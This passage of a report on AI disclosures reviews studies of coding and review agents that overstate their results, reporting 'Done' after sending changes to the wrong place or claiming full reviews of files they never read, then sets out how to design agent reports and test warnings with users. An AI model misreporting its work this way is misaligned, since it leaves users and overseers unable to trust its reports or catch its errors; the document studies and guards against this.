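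They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the changes to the wrong place, which the tests couldn't detect. Fixing such problems took a median of three more user messages and about five and a half minutes of agent time.

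Agents can also hide how much they left undone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have reviewed everything or failed to mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read from every file. The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday work.

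Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents. All nine unsupported final reports claimed that the work was complete, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest that users should reserve their checking for reports that claim the work is complete.

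Even an accurate report leaves out most of the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a median of 59 actions per session but only four claims per report, and the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Users wouldn't want to read about all 59, but there was a more serious problem. When agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than what they did. A user who approved the plan may see that the report matches it and find no reason to check the work.

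### What users read and what the report should say

People vary in how closely they review an agent's work. Of the 15 participants in *MUSE* (2026), three largely trusted the agent, eight scanned its messages selectively and four examined them in detail. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of respondents said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% said they checked its logs or reasoning.

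People who review an agent's work can still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded where 36 programmers looked and what they did while working with a coding agent. The programmers readily found faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault and misread it. Mistakes may also be hard to detect from the result alone. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent read a list of existing reviews but didn't use it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. This mistake was hard to spot in the spreadsheet and easier to see in the agent's steps.

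Because many users skim, the report should put failures and missing checks where they can't overlook them. For the team meeting, it could say:

"The restaurant has not confirmed. I did not check whether the hotel has a lift. I sent 12 invitations and bought 12 train tickets for €900."

An agent can't list everything it didn't check, but it can go through the user's requirements and say which ones it didn't confirm. The software should fill in counts and prices from the log and link each claim to its evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results, such as "all tests pass", when the log contains no action that verified them. They found one report that made this claim even though the agent had never run a test.

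A link to a web page may not be enough evidence. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports finding a product that meets every requirement, although it failed to apply the right filters and missed a better match. The user would need to see the page as the agent left it, with the filters visible.

Software can also check the report before the user reads it. A detector that Yang and colleagues built found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. A better display can also help users find errors faster, as an interface designed for the purpose did for 12 participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). But according to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the interface improved people's confidence more than their accuracy, so designers should measure how many errors users find as well as how confident they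 feel.

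## Testing whether a disclosure works

If an agent's report made users feel more confident but didn't help them find more errors, it would still look like a success in a satisfaction survey. This can happen with any disclosure, so a company has to test what people do. Wogalter and colleagues noted in 2002 that hardly anyone had tested product warnings in everyday use.

### One behaviour and six measures

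The first step is to name the behaviour that the disclosure should change. For the benefits agency's warning about new jobs, that behaviour is calling the benefits office before acting on the AI's answer. "Being aware of the AI's limits" is too vague to observe. The agency then chooses one measure for each stage.

| Stage | What the agency measures |
|---|---|
| Seen | Share of people who pick the warning out of a list that includes messages they never saw |
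| Understood | Share who can explain in their own words what it means and what to do |
| Believed relevant | How likely people think it is that this answer is wrong, with and without the warning |
| Checked | Share who call the office |
| Checked successfully | Among callers with a wrong answer, share who learn the right one |
| Acted on | Share who plan their budget around a wrong answer, and share who reject a right one |

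The last two measures require the agency to know which answers are wrong, so experimenters usually plant errors. The table separates attempted checks from successful ones, as Blanchard and colleagues recommend. If many people call but few learn the right answer, the agency should fix the phone line before it rewrites the warning.

The agency should observe what people do before asking them questions, because a question about the warning draws attention to it. It should also decide in advance which measure will determine whether the disclosure works, normally the last one. If it tested six independent measures at the usual 5% level, a disclosure with no effect would still have about a one in four chance of appearing to change at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

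### Why ratings can't replace behaviour

Observing whether people comply with a warning can be expensive or dangerous when the hazard is a chemical, so Wogalter and colleagues accept that researchers sometimes have to ask people what they would do. AI companies seldom have to rely on such answers, because their users already act on a screen and recording whether someone opens a link puts nobody at risk.

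People's stated intentions are unreliable because saying "I would check" takes no effort. In *Caution*, Green describes a 1990 study in which people judged warnings whose real effects the researchers already knew. They greatly overestimated compliance and couldn't tell the more effective versions from the less effective ones. Comparing designs side by side also distorts the results. In a 1998 study Green also describes, people who saw several warnings rated some above others, but the differences disappeared when each person saw only one. Each participant should therefore see only one version, as real users do.

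Some controlled experiments on warnings, such as the hidden-camera study of drain cleaner, recorded what people did and found large differences. Green therefore goes too far in arguing that most controlled research on warnings reveals little about real behaviour.

Recall is more useful for detecting that a disclosure failed than for proving that it worked. People who can't remember a disclosure may never have noticed it, but they can also remember one and still ignore it. Trust is no better a measure, since the experiments on flattery and persuasion showed that trust and influence can change separately.

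### What interaction logs reveal

Logs of clicks, scrolling and typing can show how people use an answer before they make a final decision. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recorded 77 people working with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to give a wrong ranking, alter 11 facts from the article and include 20 false details about the trip, and to defend these errors if challenged. For the article and the trip, they measured overreliance by how many errors remained in the participant's final work. For the rankings, they compared performance with and without the chatbot.

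Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups in which overreliance was unusually high or low. They found five patterns:

- **Copying.** In the trip task, people who relied too much on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. The others did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text.
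- **Reading first.** Careful reading of the task at the start never appeared in the groups with high overreliance.
- **Going back and forth.** In the ranking task, some people returned to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. More independent participants read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- **Rough editing.** People with high overreliance on the article task scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while others changed particular words.
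- **Hesitating, then giving in.** Nine people paused over the ranking and questioned the chatbot, for example by asking "But there is no air on the moon?", but ended up accepting its errors.

A follow-up question to the same chatbot may look like verification in a log, but it should count as a check only if it leads the user to another source.

Researchers can't yet use these patterns to identify an overreliant person. Each pattern appeared in only one or two tasks, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. The 15-minute limit may have encouraged copying, and someone who pastes more of a faulty itinerary will almost inevitably keep more of its errors. Logs are more reliable for comparing groups than for judging individuals. If people who see a disclosure edit more of what they paste and open more sources than people who don't, the disclosure is probably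 changing how they work. The software can record that someone pasted 200 words without storing the words, which may be private.

### Testing the wording

Before running a large experiment, the agency can cheaply test whether people understand its message. ANSI's pass mark for safety symbols is 85% correct answers, and the usual figure for symbols that follow the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is 67%. However, ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2014), which sets out the test method, leaves the pass mark to the body that approves the symbol. According to the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), a draft of the ANSI standard also allowed no more than 5% "critical confusions", which are misreadings that could lead someone into danger. An example for an AI system would be reading "We flag doubtful answers" to mean that a person has checked all the others.

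In ISO's test, each person sees one version of a symbol, along with a photograph or description of where it would appear. They write what they think it means and, where relevant, what they should do. For a picture of a hand near gears, the 1991 protocol's example of a poor answer is "gears and hand", with the action "be careful". A good answer is that moving gears could injure you and that you should keep your hand away. By the same standard, "be careful with AI" would be a poor answer for the agency's warning because it leaves out the phone call.

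ANSI's *Criteria for Safety Symbols* (2011) discourages multiple-choice tests because they limit the possible answers and measure understanding less accurately. They can also inflate a symbol's score, because some people who don't know its meaning guess correctly. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* (Gungor, 2023) tested 139 Turkish factory workers on 22 standard signs, with four choices for each. Thirteen signs scored at least 67% and only five scored above 85%, although most of the workers had received safety sign training. If everyone who doesn't know a sign guesses at random, a score of 67% means that only 56% know it ((0.67 − 0.25)/0.75).

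People may also understand a warning but not realise that it applies to them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires companies to test whether consumers understand a proposed drug label (*Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, 2010). Separate "self-selection" studies test whether consumers can tell if the drug is suitable for them. The agency testing the AI agent's disclosure could similarly describe ten people's questions to participants and ask which ones the warning covers.

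Even a warning that passes these tests may not change behaviour, as ISO's *Graphical symbols* (2001), an earlier edition of the test method, notes.

### Checking that the model makes the disclosure

A clear message is useless if the model leaves it out. Fixed text needs only an ordinary software test on each device and with a screen reader. A disclosure in the model's own words needs many more trials because a persona or a small change in a question can make the model omit it, as happened in the tests of identity disclosure.

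Suppose the agency lets its chatbot word the warning about new jobs itself. Testers could ask about a new job at the 1st, 30th and 100th turn of a conversation, under three personas and in four languages. With 20 phrasings of the question for each of the 36 combinations, they would run 720 conversations. They should also ask questions that need no warning, to see how often the chatbot gives one anyway. Fluent speakers should grade some of the answers in each language, because a translated warning may leave out the instruction.

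If the warning appears in all 720 conversations, the true failure rate for that mix is probably below about 0.4% (a common rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of trials). But for any single combination, 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%. The agency should therefore run extra trials for its most common languages and for the combinations most likely to fail. If the warning is still unreliable in any of these, the agency should move it into fixed text. It should repeat the tests after every change to the model or its instructions.

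### How many people a test needs

To find out whether the disclosure changes behaviour, the agency randomly assigns people to see it or not. The number of people it needs depends on the smallest effect it wants to detect. Researchers often express this as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

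*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For *d* = 0.15, the formula gives about 700 people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited that many for each of the four groups in their experiment on flattery labels, or 2,800 in total.

The table shows what a test can detect with smaller groups. The last column gives roughly equivalent results for a disclosure meant to increase checking, assuming 10% of people check without it.

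| People in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection (*d*) | Share who would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.79 | 45% |
| 50 | 0.56 | 33% |
| 200 | 0.28 | 20% |
| 700 | 0.15 | 15% |

A study of 50 people split into two groups can reliably detect only a large effect. If the true effect were 0.15, the study would find a significant difference only about 8% of the time. When it found a significant benefit, it would estimate the effect at 0.55 or more, nearly four times its true size. A small study is still useful for testing the wording, since a designer who sees 20 of 50 people misread a message knows enough to rewrite it.

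Showing each person more answers adds less information than the total number of answers suggests. In the experiment with a "Web Search" button, most participants either always or never opened a non-AI website, so what a person did on the first few answers largely predicted what they did on the rest. If the correlation between a person's responses to any two answers is 0.5, showing 20 answers to each of 50 people provides about as much information as showing one answer to each of 95 people (1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5)).

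### Deciding that an effect is too small to matter

Before the test, the agency can decide how large an improvement would justify the disclosure, using the same kind of rule as Ibrahim and colleagues did for the flattery labels. Suppose it chooses five percentage points, because a smaller increase in checking would prevent too little harm to be worth the interruption. It can then compare the whole 95% confidence interval with that figure to tell whether the disclosure is useless or the study was too small.

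| 95% interval for the increase in checking | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 12 points | The disclosure works well enough |
| 1 to 4 points | It works, but too little to matter |
| −2 to 3 points | Any benefit is too small to matter |
| −2 to 9 points | The test is inconclusive |

The second result is statistically significant, but the agency should still look for something better. The fourth is not significant, but the true benefit could still be well above five points, so the agency needs to test more people before giving up on the disclosure.

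Showing that an effect is too small to matter can take more people than detecting one. With 700 people in each group and no true effect, the whole confidence interval would fall below *d* = 0.15 about 80% of the time. If the disclosure had a real but trivial effect of 0.05, that chance would drop to about 46%. Raising it to 80% would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

### What laboratory studies miss

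Most experiments on AI disclosures last less than a couple of hours. In the experimental app store, a test run only on the first day would have missed the decline in caution over the next three weeks.

Participants also lack real users' goals and have less to lose. Green points out that people absorbed in an everyday task rarely notice anything unrelated to it, whereas study participants are alert and lose nothing by complying. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might earn less if they didn't take the study seriously, but none of them would travel to Copenhagen relying on the wrong ticket prices. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to real life by having people discuss their own disputes.

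The agency has to measure how often people **reject right answers**, as well as how often they accept wrong ones. These rejections are easy to overlook because experimenters plant far more errors than a good system makes. As with hedges, a disclosure that helps when half the answers are wrong can do more harm than good when only 5% are.

A trial in the live service solves many of these problems. The agency should assign each user to one version for the whole trial, so that repeated exposure has time to take effect, and compare the first week with the sixth. It can't ethically plant errors about people's real benefits, so specialists have to grade genuine answers and quickly contact anyone who received a wrong one. Relying on genuine errors makes the trial much larger. If 20% of answers about new jobs are wrong and each user asks one question, the agency needs about 3,500 users per group to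 get 700 with a wrong answer. At an error rate of 5%, it would need 14,000 per group.

### What to monitor after release

Medicines regulators also have to find out whether safety information works once it is in use. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2024) suggests looking at whether the information reaches people, what they know about the risk, what they do and what happens to their health. The benefits agency can track similar outcomes and decide in advance which results would make it change its approach. The thresholds below are illustrative.

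| What the agency tracks | Result that calls for action | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the warning appears when it should | Missing from more than 1% of answers about new jobs | Move it into fixed text |
| Error rate for new jobs | Falls from 20% to below 5% | Withdraw the warning or limit it to the questions that still cause errors |
| Increase in checking | The whole 95% interval is below five points | Replace the warning with an easier check or a guard |
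| Change over time | The increase halves within two months | Show the warning less often or change its appearance |
| Right answers rejected | They cost people more than the warning saves | Withdraw it |
| Serious harm | Someone loses a home after following a wrong answer | Send these questions to staff while investigating |

To keep measuring the increase in checking, the agency needs a small, randomly chosen group that doesn't see the warning. Withholding the warning is acceptable while its benefit is uncertain, but not once the agency has good evidence that it prevents serious harm. The agency also can't withhold a legally required disclosure, though it can compare different versions.

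An agency shouldn't withdraw a warning because of one bad week. If it tested for a change every week at the 5% level, it would get two or three false alarms a year (52 × 0.05 = 2.6), so it should confirm the result with new data unless people are in danger. If the warning turns out to be ineffective and the chatbot still gets one in five of these answers wrong, the agency should stop the chatbot from answering questions about new jobs until it has a better safeguard, because removing the warning alone would leave the hazard in place.
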